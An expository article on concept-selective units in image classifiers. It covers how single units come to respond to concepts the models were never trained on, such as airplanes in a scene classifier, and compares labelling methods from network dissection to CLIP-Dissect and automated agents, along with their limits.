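# Unintended concept-selective units in neural networks, and what they mean for explanations of single neurons

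## What is a concept-selective unit, and when is it unintended?

Image classifiers are neural networks that sort pictures into categories. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied one that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway", "hangar" and "ski resort". Its training photographs were labeled only by scene, yet it contains a unit (a single artificial neuron) that responds to airplanes.

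If a unit responds to airplanes and is active on a picture that the network calls a runway, that does not establish that the network chose "runway" because there was an airplane. The network could contain the unit and still reach its answer in another way. The explanation may be true, and it is appealing because the unit has a name and was active on the picture. Most of the dispute over concept-selective units is about whether and how a unit's response can support such an explanation.

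### Units, layers, labels and the tools for studying them

A neural network calculates in stages called *layers*. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the last layer produces a score for every category. A *unit* is a part of a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's *activation*.

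Many image networks are convolutional, which means that a unit repeats the same small calculation at every position in the image. The unit therefore has a grid of activations, called its *activation map*, with high values wherever the pattern it responds to occurs. In the scene classifier that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map.

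A *label* is the answer that people have attached to a training example, such as "bedroom". The *training objective* turns the network's errors on those labels into one number, the loss, and training adjusts the weights step by step to lower it. The designers choose how heavily to penalise each kind of error. For example, they may penalise mistaking a leopard for an elephant more than mistaking it for a cheetah, or penalise both alike (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). The objective scores only the final output. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle should respond to, so researchers have to discover it.

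In this field, a *concept* is a property, such as "airplane", "striped" or "negative sentiment", that people can name and recognise in inputs. A unit is *concept-selective* if it is more active on inputs that contain the concept than on others. The concept is *unintended* if the network represents it even though it was not a label or target in training.

One standard tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a layer's activations after the network itself has been trained and frozen. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a single linear layer as the probe and generally trained it on labels other than those the network had learned from. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

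*Ablation* means switching a unit off and measuring how the output changes. Bau and colleagues do this by forcing the unit's output to zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. A *saliency map* is an overlay on the input that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output, such as "runway". It is meant to show where in the image the evidence for that output lies, whereas a concept label on a unit is a claim about what the unit picks out.

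### Selective units and grandmother cells

Calling a unit "selective" is a weak claim. Neuroscientists call the strong version a *grandmother cell*, a hypothetical neuron that responds to all instances of one thing (your grandmother, from any angle and in any light) and to nothing else. Jerry Lettvin coined the term around 1969 in a course at MIT, where he told a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's fixation on his mother by removing several thousand cells that responded only to mothers, then turned to grandmother cells. Others mostly used the idea as a straw man. Recordings from 2005, in which a neuron in a human brain responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, seemed to support it, but the researchers argued for sparse coding (few neurons per thing) and against grandmother cells.

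A unit can be selective for a concept even when most of the inputs it fires on don't contain that concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show an airplane, and a unit fires on 90 of those 100 and on 495 of the other 9,900. It is 18 times as likely to fire on an airplane photograph as on any other, so people would readily call it airplane-selective. But only 90 of the 585 photographs it fires on, about 15%, show an airplane.

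Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer a way to put this formally. They wrote for people who study brains, but the formulas carry over. Let *s* be the feature (airplane or no airplane) and *r* the response. H(*s*) is the entropy of *s*, the uncertainty about it before one looks at the response, and I(*s*;*r*) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one of the two reduces the uncertainty about the other. Then:

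- sensitivity = I(*s*;*r*) / H(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes;
- specificity = I(*s*;*r*) / H(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for.

An ideal grandmother cell that is either on or off scores 1 on both, since feature and response fix each other completely. The invented unit scores about 0.41 and 0.10. (Doctors use the same two words for different quantities, and by their definitions this unit would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which sounds a good deal better.)

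Pohl and colleagues use apples to illustrate another problem. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying color and ripeness separately, for example by including ripe green apples. Similarly, a unit that fires on airplanes may be tuned to something that tends to accompany airplanes, and a researcher who doesn't vary that other thing won't detect the difference.

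### Detecting a concept, carrying it, using it

Three claims about the airplane unit need different evidence. A researcher can test whether the unit detects airplanes by comparing its activations on pictures with and without them, and can use a probe to test whether the layer carries information about airplanes. To test whether the network's output depends on the unit as it would if the unit represented airplanes, the researcher has to intervene on the unit, for example by ablating it.

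If a unit detects a concept, its layer contains information about that concept, but a layer can also contain the information without any such unit. For example, the information could be spread over two hundred units, none of them noticeably selective, and a probe that adds up all their activations would still find it. Neither a selective unit nor information in the layer is enough to establish how the concept affects the network's output, if at all.

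In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) further distinguish between whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format the rest of the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find food, so information about it isn't useful, however easy it is to read from the rat's brain. The retina's output contains very useful information about an object's identity, but a simple readout can extract it only after much further processing. A probe tests for information in a usable format, but Baker and colleagues are explicit that this kind of analysis cannot show whether the system uses it.

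Freiesleben builds the distinction into a definition. On his account a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- *Coactivation*: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- *Functional role*: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the prediction.

For example, a part of a network would represent addition if it were active whenever the network adds, and if removing it made the network fail at sums it used to get right. Lettvin's neurosurgeon checked both conditions.

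A small invented network shows how a unit can meet the first and fail the second. The network sorts pictures into "runway" and "harbour". Its last layer before the output has three units, each either 0 or 1. T responds to tarmac, W to water and P to airplanes. The score for "runway" is 3T + P, and for "harbour" it is 3W + P. The network converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the difference between them.

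For a picture of an airliner on a runway, the scores are 4 and 1, which gives "runway" a probability of 95%. Ablating P lowers the scores to 3 and 0, but the difference is still 3, so the probability is still 95%. Ablation leaves the probabilities for every other picture unchanged too. P detects airplanes perfectly, and a probe could identify them from this layer without error, but an explanation of the network's output that cites the airplane is false.

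Changing one weight, so that the score for "runway" becomes 3T + 2P, makes the explanation partly true. The airliner picture now gets 98%, and ablation lowers this to 95%. An airplane now raises the score for "runway", as one would expect, although the tarmac still contributes more.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a requirement to information and use, which is that the activations can *misrepresent* the property. Roughly, someone who tampers with the activations should be able to make the network behave as though the property were present when it is not. The altered network meets this requirement, since setting P to 1 on a picture of a harbour without an airplane lowers the probability of "harbour" from 95% to 88%.

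Not everyone wants such a strict notion of representation, and Baker and colleagues decline to rank the stricter notions above the looser ones. An engineer who plans to reuse a network for a new task needs only the right information in a usable format, even if the original network did nothing with it. That seems right for engineering, but it is hard to see how anything less than Freiesleben's two conditions would be enough for someone who has to explain a decision.

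### Three senses of "unintended"

Writers on unintended concepts mean at least three different things by the phrase, or by phrases like it.

Some concepts are useful for the task but missing from the labels. A scene classifier is trained with the label "bedroom" but not "bed", yet beds are a large part of what makes a room a bedroom. Zhou and colleagues tested how much their network relied on such objects. They took correctly classified pictures in which people had outlined every object, and deleted the objects one by one, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was still there at the end in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase was still there in 96% of bookstores. Because the experiment only measured how deleting regions of the picture affected the final score, it shows that beds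 matter to the output but not whether any single unit stands for them. For concepts like these, "unintended" means little more than that nobody included them in the training labels.

Other concepts are irrelevant, meaning they neither help with the task nor correlate with the labels. Hermann and Lampinen created this situation deliberately, using images in which shape, texture and colour vary independently. They trained networks to classify one property, such as shape, and then probed the upper layers for the other two. The probes did better than chance (one in seven), but worse than probes on the same architecture before training. Random weights already passed the irrelevant properties along, and training partly suppressed them, so the network can't be said to have *learned* them. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) reserves the phrase "unintentionally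 learned concepts" for irrelevant concepts, with race in a gender classifier as its leading example.

Shortcuts are features that predict the label only through an accident of the data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a decent guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. They define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A unit for metal tokens would be unintended in a sense that should worry a doctor, and an explanation that left it out would be a bad one.

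The line between a useful concept and a shortcut is blurry. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. But shape, position and the number of white pixels all solved the original problem equally well, and they concede that which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and any definition has to compare one feature with another.

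Bau and colleagues found a snow unit among those that matter most for recognizing a "ski resort", and few people would object to that. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which people generally regard as a mistake. Both networks use the same concept, and the units might be the same too, as far as one can tell from activations. The two cases differ in their labels and in how the pictures were collected.

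It can also be unclear whether a concept is irrelevant, because a concept that is uncorrelated with the labels can still be useful. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of object in cluttered images. They placed, turned and scaled each object at random, so these properties were unrelated to its category. The networks were recurrent and processed each image four times, feeding activations from later layers back into earlier ones. Probes for position, orientation and size, each of which had two possible values, were right 65.2% of the time on the first pass and 84.9% on the fourth.

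Thorat and colleagues then replaced the feedback with feedback from an image in which the object was in a different position. This impaired recognition more than a control disturbance of the same size did, probably because a network that has located the object can filter out the clutter around it. Someone who had checked only whether position correlated with the labels would have concluded that position was irrelevant.

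## How is a unit given a concept label?

The airplane unit in the scene classifier is unit 150 of the 512 in its layer, and Bau and colleagues labeled it "airplane" after training. Every labeling method starts from a selection of the unit's activations and a vocabulary, and both choices limit which labels the method can produce.

### Asking people

Zhou and colleagues had people label the units. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and showed people the region of each image that the unit responded to. To estimate the size of these regions, they put a small patch over an image at about 5,000 different positions and ran each altered copy through the network. If hiding a spot changed the unit's activation a lot, the unit depended on that spot. In the deepest layer they measured, the regions were about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allowed up to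 195.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then described the common theme of the 60 regions in their own words. They marked the images that didn't fit the theme and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. Three of the images shown barely activated the unit and were included as a check. Workers couldn't submit the task unless they marked these images as misfits.

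A unit's *precision* is the share of images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues kept units with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed.

The main advantage of this protocol is that workers can name a theme that no researcher thought of in advance. But the same worker also judges how well the images fit the theme, and images fit a broad theme more easily than a narrow one. A unit that responds only to poodles would get a precision of 100% under the label "dog". Nothing in the 60 images would reveal the mistake, because the workers never see the dogs that the unit doesn't respond to.

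### Network dissection

People are also slow. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, object that human evaluation doesn't scale to networks as large as ResNet, a family of image classifiers with many layers. Their alternative, network dissection, comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. The idea is to treat each unit as if its job were to outline one concept in pictures, and to measure how good the outlines are. The steps are:

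1. Assemble images in which the outlines of many concepts are already known.
2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations, and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the outline of every concept in turn, and compute an overlap score.
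6. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

To label units, Bau and colleagues first merged five existing collections of labelled images into one called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". People had supplied all the labels except the colours, which software assigned.

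The overlap score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If *M*(x) is the set of pixels that the unit marks in image x, and *L*(x) is the set of pixels that carry the concept's label, then

IoU = Σ |*M*(x) ∩ *L*(x)| / Σ |*M*(x) ∪ *L*(x)|

where |·| counts pixels and both sums run over the images. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 300, and they share 40. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 40 = 360 pixels, so the IoU is 40/360, or 0.11. The unit would comfortably count as a detector, even though 60 of its 100 pixels lie outside the concept and it misses 260 of the concept's 300.

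The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's kind. Most of the street scenes, for example, have no texture labels, so including them would wrongly lower a "striped" unit's score when it responded to a striped awning.

In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a separate network trained to outline things in pictures. This gave them 1,825 concepts to choose from. They also lowered the activation threshold, so that a unit counts as active on its top 1% of positions instead of its top 0.5%. They still used the 4% cutoff to list which concepts the units match. Unit 150 passed it with a score of 9.0% for "airplane".

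### A ceiling on the score

Nine percent sounds poor for a unit that people hold up as an airplane detector. Some of that is arithmetic. If a unit is active on a share *a* of all positions and a concept covers a share *q*, they can't share more than the smaller of the two, and together they can't cover less than the larger. So

IoU ≤ min(*a*, *q*) / max(*a*, *q*)

and since the threshold fixes *a*, the best possible score depends only on how much of the images the concept covers.

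| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU if the unit is active on 1% | Highest possible IoU if the unit is active on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With the 2020 threshold, then, only concepts that cover between 0.04% and 25% of positions can pass the 4% line. With the 2017 threshold the range is 0.02% to 12.5%. (The 2017 figures are approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the images that have the right kind of label.)

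A concept can be too common to be assigned as a label. If walls cover 30% of the pictures' area, a unit that fires only on walls marks its top 1% of positions, all of them on walls, and scores 0.033, which is too low for the label "wall". Colours come close to this limit in the 2017 version. Eleven colour names cover every pixel between them, so a colour covers about 9% of positions on average, and the best possible score for such a colour is about 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't be assigned as a label. This matters in early layers, where colour units can be common. When people described the units in the first layer of a scene classifier, Zhou and colleagues counted 36 colour units among the 57 that were interpretable.

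Units that detect rare concepts can go unlabelled because the threshold counts a unit as "active" on 1% of positions, however rarely its concept appears. If wristwatches cover 0.03% of positions, 97% of a perfect wristwatch unit's active area must lie elsewhere, on positions where its activation may be close to zero. The unit scores at most 0.03 and gets no label. A unit that detects the small metal tokens on X-ray scans could go unlabelled for the same reason.

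For concepts of intermediate size, 4% is a low threshold. If a concept covers 1% of positions, the ideal size, a unit passes when about 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but more than nine-tenths of the marked area can still lie outside the concept. The same score can also describe different units. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the scene images, unit 150's score of 9.0% would mean that it marks about half of all airplane area and that 10% of its own marked area falls on airplanes. If airplanes covered 1%, both figures would be about 17%.

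The area a concept covers also affects whether it becomes the label. Suppose sky covers 20% of positions and clouds cover 2%. A unit marks 1% of positions, all of them sky, and 30% of those are also cloud. "Sky" scores only 0.05, even though it fits every marked position, while "cloud" scores 0.11 and becomes the label.

Bau and colleagues defended the cut-off in 2017 by pointing out that moving it changes the number of detectors in every network but not which networks have more. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to compare networks, but it helps little in determining what a particular unit responds to.

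They also acknowledged that the labels depend on the vocabulary. A unit whose concept is missing from Broden will score badly, or it may get the nearest available word instead. For example, human raters called one unit in a scene classifier a "windows" detector, but network dissection labelled it "chequered".

### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the outlines, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU, but let a label be a formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit's label was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

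There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses a *beam search*. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those by one concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten highest-scoring results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. If the maximum length is one, the method is the same as network dissection.

Longer formulas matched unit 106 of the scene classifier better. The best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and explicitly excluded football fields. "Bullring" would have been a badly misleading label, because the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer's 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099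 with ten, and hardly improved with more.

Some of this improvement is easy to get, though. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) rewrites the IoU as the shared area divided by the sum of the unit's active area and the "extras", the area that the label covers where the unit is inactive. It follows that adding a separate concept with OR raises the score whenever the new concept's shared area, divided by its extras, is greater than the current IoU. If the current IoU is 0.05, the unit only has to be active on about 5% of the new concept's area. That is ten times the unit's usual rate, so the association is real, but the unit is inactive on the other 95%. A long formula may therefore include many concepts for which the unit is mostly inactive.

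A formula also can't express an idea that its parts don't contain. Mu and Andreas found a unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". After looking at the pictures, they decided that it responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. They inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. The formulas look much the same in both cases, since OR can join varieties of one thing or several unrelated things.

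Beam search can miss the best formula, because the best long formula may extend a short one that didn't make the top ten. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that guarantees the highest-scoring formula, and found that beam search had missed it for 10–40% of explanations when concepts overlap. Like earlier work, their search assumes that no concept appears twice and that formulas grow by one concept at a time, so it can't produce a label such as "(red AND car) OR (green AND tree)". The score is still the IoU, so the winning formula has the same ceiling as any other label.

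All these labels describe only a unit's strongest activations. If a unit responds strongly to airplanes and moderately to birds, the top 0.5% of its activations could all come from airplanes, and the label would leave out birds. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) includes the weaker activations by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges by strength and searching for a separate formula for each range.

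### Free text

Both kinds of network dissection need pictures in which someone or something has outlined every concept. Two methods from 2022 do without the outlines.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which captions units much as other programs caption photographs. Its input is the 15 images that activate the unit most, each masked to show where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. To train it, the developers collected these sets of images for about 20,000 units from seven networks and, for each set, asked three people to describe what the images had in common.

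Choosing the most probable caption would favour phrases that fit almost any unit. MILAN instead looks for the description *d* that maximises

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

where *E* is the set of images, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those images with *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. The developers set λ to 0.2. Suppose people would call a unit's images "objects" with probability 10% and "splashes of water" with probability 8%, but use "objects" for 5% of all units and "splashes of water" for one in 10,000. "Objects" scores −1.7 and "splashes of water" −0.7, so the more specific phrase wins.

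MILAN's descriptions can be as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no list of objects and colours would contain. But MILAN was trained on captions people wrote for certain networks, and it does poorly on things those captions didn't cover. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. A fluent description also doesn't show how well it fits the unit, whereas an IoU of 0.05 at least looks weak.

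The other method is CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). It uses CLIP, a model trained to give a high similarity score to images and texts that belong together. The user supplies any set of images, which don't need labels, and any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word, which produces a column of numbers for each word. The unit's column contains its average activation on each image. The label is the word whose column best matches the unit's.

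The choice of matching measure makes a large difference. Cosine similarity between the two columns did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. The measure that worked best focuses mainly on the images that activate the unit strongly and, like MILAN's, gives lower scores to words that would fit any image.

CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet in four minutes, but it averages each unit's activation map, which discards location. On a 13 by 13 map, a value of 169 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as a value of 1 everywhere, so the method can't distinguish a unit that responds strongly to a small object from one that responds weakly to the whole scene. It also can't distinguish an airplane unit from a runway unit if airplanes and runways usually appear in the same pictures. With a list of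 single words, it can't assign the label "vertical rails", though a user could add the phrase to the list.

A later method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses one model to caption each of a unit's top images and a language model to merge the captions into one description, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025). It needs neither a word list nor human captions of units. The description still comes only from the top images, so it is liable to include whatever appears alongside the concept in them.

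### Models that test their own descriptions

The remedy for accompanying features is to vary them, as with the ripe green apples. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* with a system called MAIA, which gives a model that handles both images and text tools for experimenting on another network. On their project page, they criticise learned labelling methods, including MILAN, for producing hypotheses in one step, from a limited set of inputs and often with low precision.

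*AnyBottle* (2026) reproduces the instructions that a version of MAIA follows to label a unit. MAIA can retrieve the images that activate the unit most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images, and run any image through the unit to get its activation and activation map. In each round, it writes a short piece of code with one to three prompts or edits, then uses the results to revise its hypothesis. It stops after at most 25 rounds and gives a description and a short label.

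For the airplane unit, the top images might all show airliners on tarmac. The model could edit out the airliner, or generate images of an airliner in the sky and a toy plane on a carpet. If the unit stops activating when the airliner is removed and activates again for the toy plane, "airplane" describes it better than "runway". Network dissection and CLIP-Dissect can only make this comparison if the dataset already contains suitable images.

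The main weakness of this method is that it depends on which experiments the model chooses. If the model never tests a bird or a white cross on a blue background, it won't find that the unit responds to those as well. Generated pictures can also differ from photographs in unintended ways that affect the unit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools but studies which visual attributes a model relies on, rather than how to label a unit.

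Similar systems now exist for language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating model that directs other models to find features, explain them and test the explanations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts these features from the activations of a whole layer, so they are not single units.

Other recent methods also test labels but fix the experiment in advance, which takes less computation. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model receives up to five of the examples that most strongly activate a feature and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". A model then classifies fresh examples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, by whether they match the description. The score is F1, which is high only if the description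 fits most of the activating examples and few of the random ones. Using random examples makes the test easy. If the feature responds to runways, the description "airplanes" will still score well, because most random pictures contain neither.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a label on images generated from it. They first exclude units without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median. For each remaining unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the most active region, group the crops into clusters, and use CLIP to pick two concepts per cluster from a list. An image generator then makes pictures of each concept. The *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that push the unit above its 99th-percentile activation on real images.

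One unit in the study had two candidate labels that both seemed plausible from its top images. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong. The method assigns concepts to each cluster separately, so it can give a unit several labels, while CLIP-Dissect gives it a single word.

On a ResNet-50, their labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's. But their verification step discards every label whose activation rate is below the initial average and then recomputes the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without that step, their labels averaged 73%. This is still a clear lead over CLIP-Dissect, but it is 15 percentage points, about half the headline lead of 28.

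The test also depends on the generator producing images like those the network was trained on. The average rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% for a scene classifier, and the generated satellite images looked quite different from real ones in perspective and texture.

An activation rate does not show when a label is too narrow, whereas the precision that Zhou and colleagues measured does not show when a label is too broad. A unit that responds to every kind of dog will respond to nearly every generated image of a poodle, so the label "poodle" will score very high. Researchers would have to test the unit on other breeds, such as beagles, to find that the label is too narrow.

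## Which concepts outside the training task have been found in single units?

### Objects in scene classifiers

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found more object units in a network trained to recognise scenes than in one with the same architecture trained to recognise objects. Workers described the units of both networks in the way set out above. The scene network had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs in a collection called Places, whose labels name only scenes. The object network had learned 1,000 categories of object from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, each centred on one labelled object.

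The object network had more units for colours and for parts of objects than the scene network. Its object units mostly matched its training labels. For example, of the 256 units at the end of its convolutional layers, 15 responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs or bodies. In the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp, and the people units responded to people of different sizes or people doing different things.

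The number of object units depends somewhat on who is judging. Zhou and colleagues counted 115 of the scene network's 256 units as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 object units. In 2017, they had new raters check the units' descriptions. The raters accepted the descriptions of 194 units, including 114 object units. In the first layer, they accepted only two object units.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the scene network had units for some objects and not others. They used annotated pictures to find which object best distinguished each scene from the others. Across objects, the number of units correlated more strongly with how many scenes the object best distinguished (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). This fits their test of deleting objects from pictures one by one, in which paintings remained in 81% of art gallery pictures and a carousel in 75% of amusement park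 pictures.

### The airplane unit

The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected in 2020 is larger and has 365 categories. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can match the same concept, and unit 150 is not the only one that matched "airplane". The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

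Five of the 365 categories relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these categories don't always show an airplane.

Bau and colleagues measured an IoU of 9.0% for unit 150. They also tested the unit by running ImageNet photographs through the scene network and recording the unit's highest activation on each. A cutoff of 23.4 separated ImageNet's two airplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other categories with a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs above the cutoff and the share of other photographs below it.

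This test is more convincing than the IoU alone, because the photographs come from a different collection and centre on the object. A unit that responded only to tarmac would miss airliners in flight, but it is harder to rule out that the unit responds to sky.

As with the invented airplane unit earlier, though, most of the photographs above the cutoff need not show an airplane. Only about 200 in every 100,000 ImageNet photographs belong to the two airplane categories, so if both rates are 85.6%, these categories supply about 1% of the photographs that pass. (The true figure may be better, since the two rates needn't be equal and other categories, such as "aircraft carrier", can show airplanes too.)

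Zhou and colleagues tracked the units of a smaller scene network during training. One unit that ended up matching airplanes had first matched roads, and another went from matching roads to matching cars. These units may have responded to the surroundings first and later narrowed to the object, although a change of label can't establish that.

### Training without scene labels

Scene labels may indirectly train a network to detect objects. For example, detecting airplanes helps it tell hangars from warehouses. Bau and colleagues therefore also dissected a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns without labels to produce pictures that resemble its training photographs. Their GAN was trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens and uses 15 layers to turn 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen.

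In the layer that matched the most objects and parts, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. This layer is in the middle of the network, whereas most object units in the classifier are at the end.

A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so "detection" has a different meaning here. A unit that matches lamp shades is part of the calculation that draws them. Bau and colleagues compared the units' activation maps with the objects in the finished pictures. A cutoff on one window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window. The generator also drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce them.

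The GAN developed object units without hundreds of scene labels. But people had selected its photographs for being kitchens, so it doesn't quite show that such units can arise without any human sorting.

The 2017 dissections covered many more training tasks. Bau and colleagues compared classifiers with *self-supervised* networks, which learn from answers taken from the data themselves. For example, one network learned to reassemble the shuffled pieces of a picture, one to put video frames in order, one to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame, and one to colour black-and-white photographs. The longer study by Zhou and colleagues included 12 such tasks. All but one of the networks used the small architecture of the 2014 comparison or one derived from it.

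The network trained to classify 365 scenes had the largest number of different detectors, more than the one trained on ImageNet's objects. The self-supervised networks had many texture units but few object units. The sound and puzzle networks had some units for objects and parts, which is plausible for sound, since recognising a car helps to predict the noise it makes.

The colouring network had almost no colour units, perhaps because its input was grey, so its units had no colour to respond to. This is a simpler explanation than the one Bau and colleagues suggest, that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. Theirs is odd here because this network has to produce colours.

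Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, and many object units emerged. This is less surprising, because captions name objects.

### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional, and most are about a decade old. Many newer image models are *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. Network dissection doesn't support these models without changes. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) solves this by arranging the patches' activations by their positions in the picture to form a map.

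*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) instead used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 units in each of the 12 blocks of four transformers with the same architecture but different training. One had learned the categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and CLIP had learned to match pictures with texts. The other two had learned without labels, MAE by filling in hidden parts of pictures and DINOv2 from 142 million images.

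In all four networks, colour units were the largest group in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while units for objects, animals and plants became much more common. Early units also shared labels more often. In the first layer of the transformer trained on categories, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas most labels in late layers occurred only once or twice.

Convolutional networks show the same order, but their architecture partly forces it because early units receive only a small region of the image. A transformer could in principle respond to whole objects in its first layers, but it doesn't, which suggests that the order is related to how complex concepts build on simpler ones.

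The training task also seems to affect which concepts single units represent. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units were for activities, such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. MAE had more texture units than the other models.

The shortage of object units in networks trained without labels is less clear in DINOv2. It had a very high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things in its late layers, and its share of object units rose steeply in the last layer. This could be due to better training, far more data or the different method of labelling units. The pattern may not hold for related models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes DINO, an earlier model, as focusing on colours and textures, but it compares connections between concepts across layers rather than counting units.

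Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels whose match score was above the average for their layer. About 40% of units passed, but a cutoff at the average would pass many units even if all the labels were poor. The results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of concept appear where in the network than about how many transformer units have a good label.

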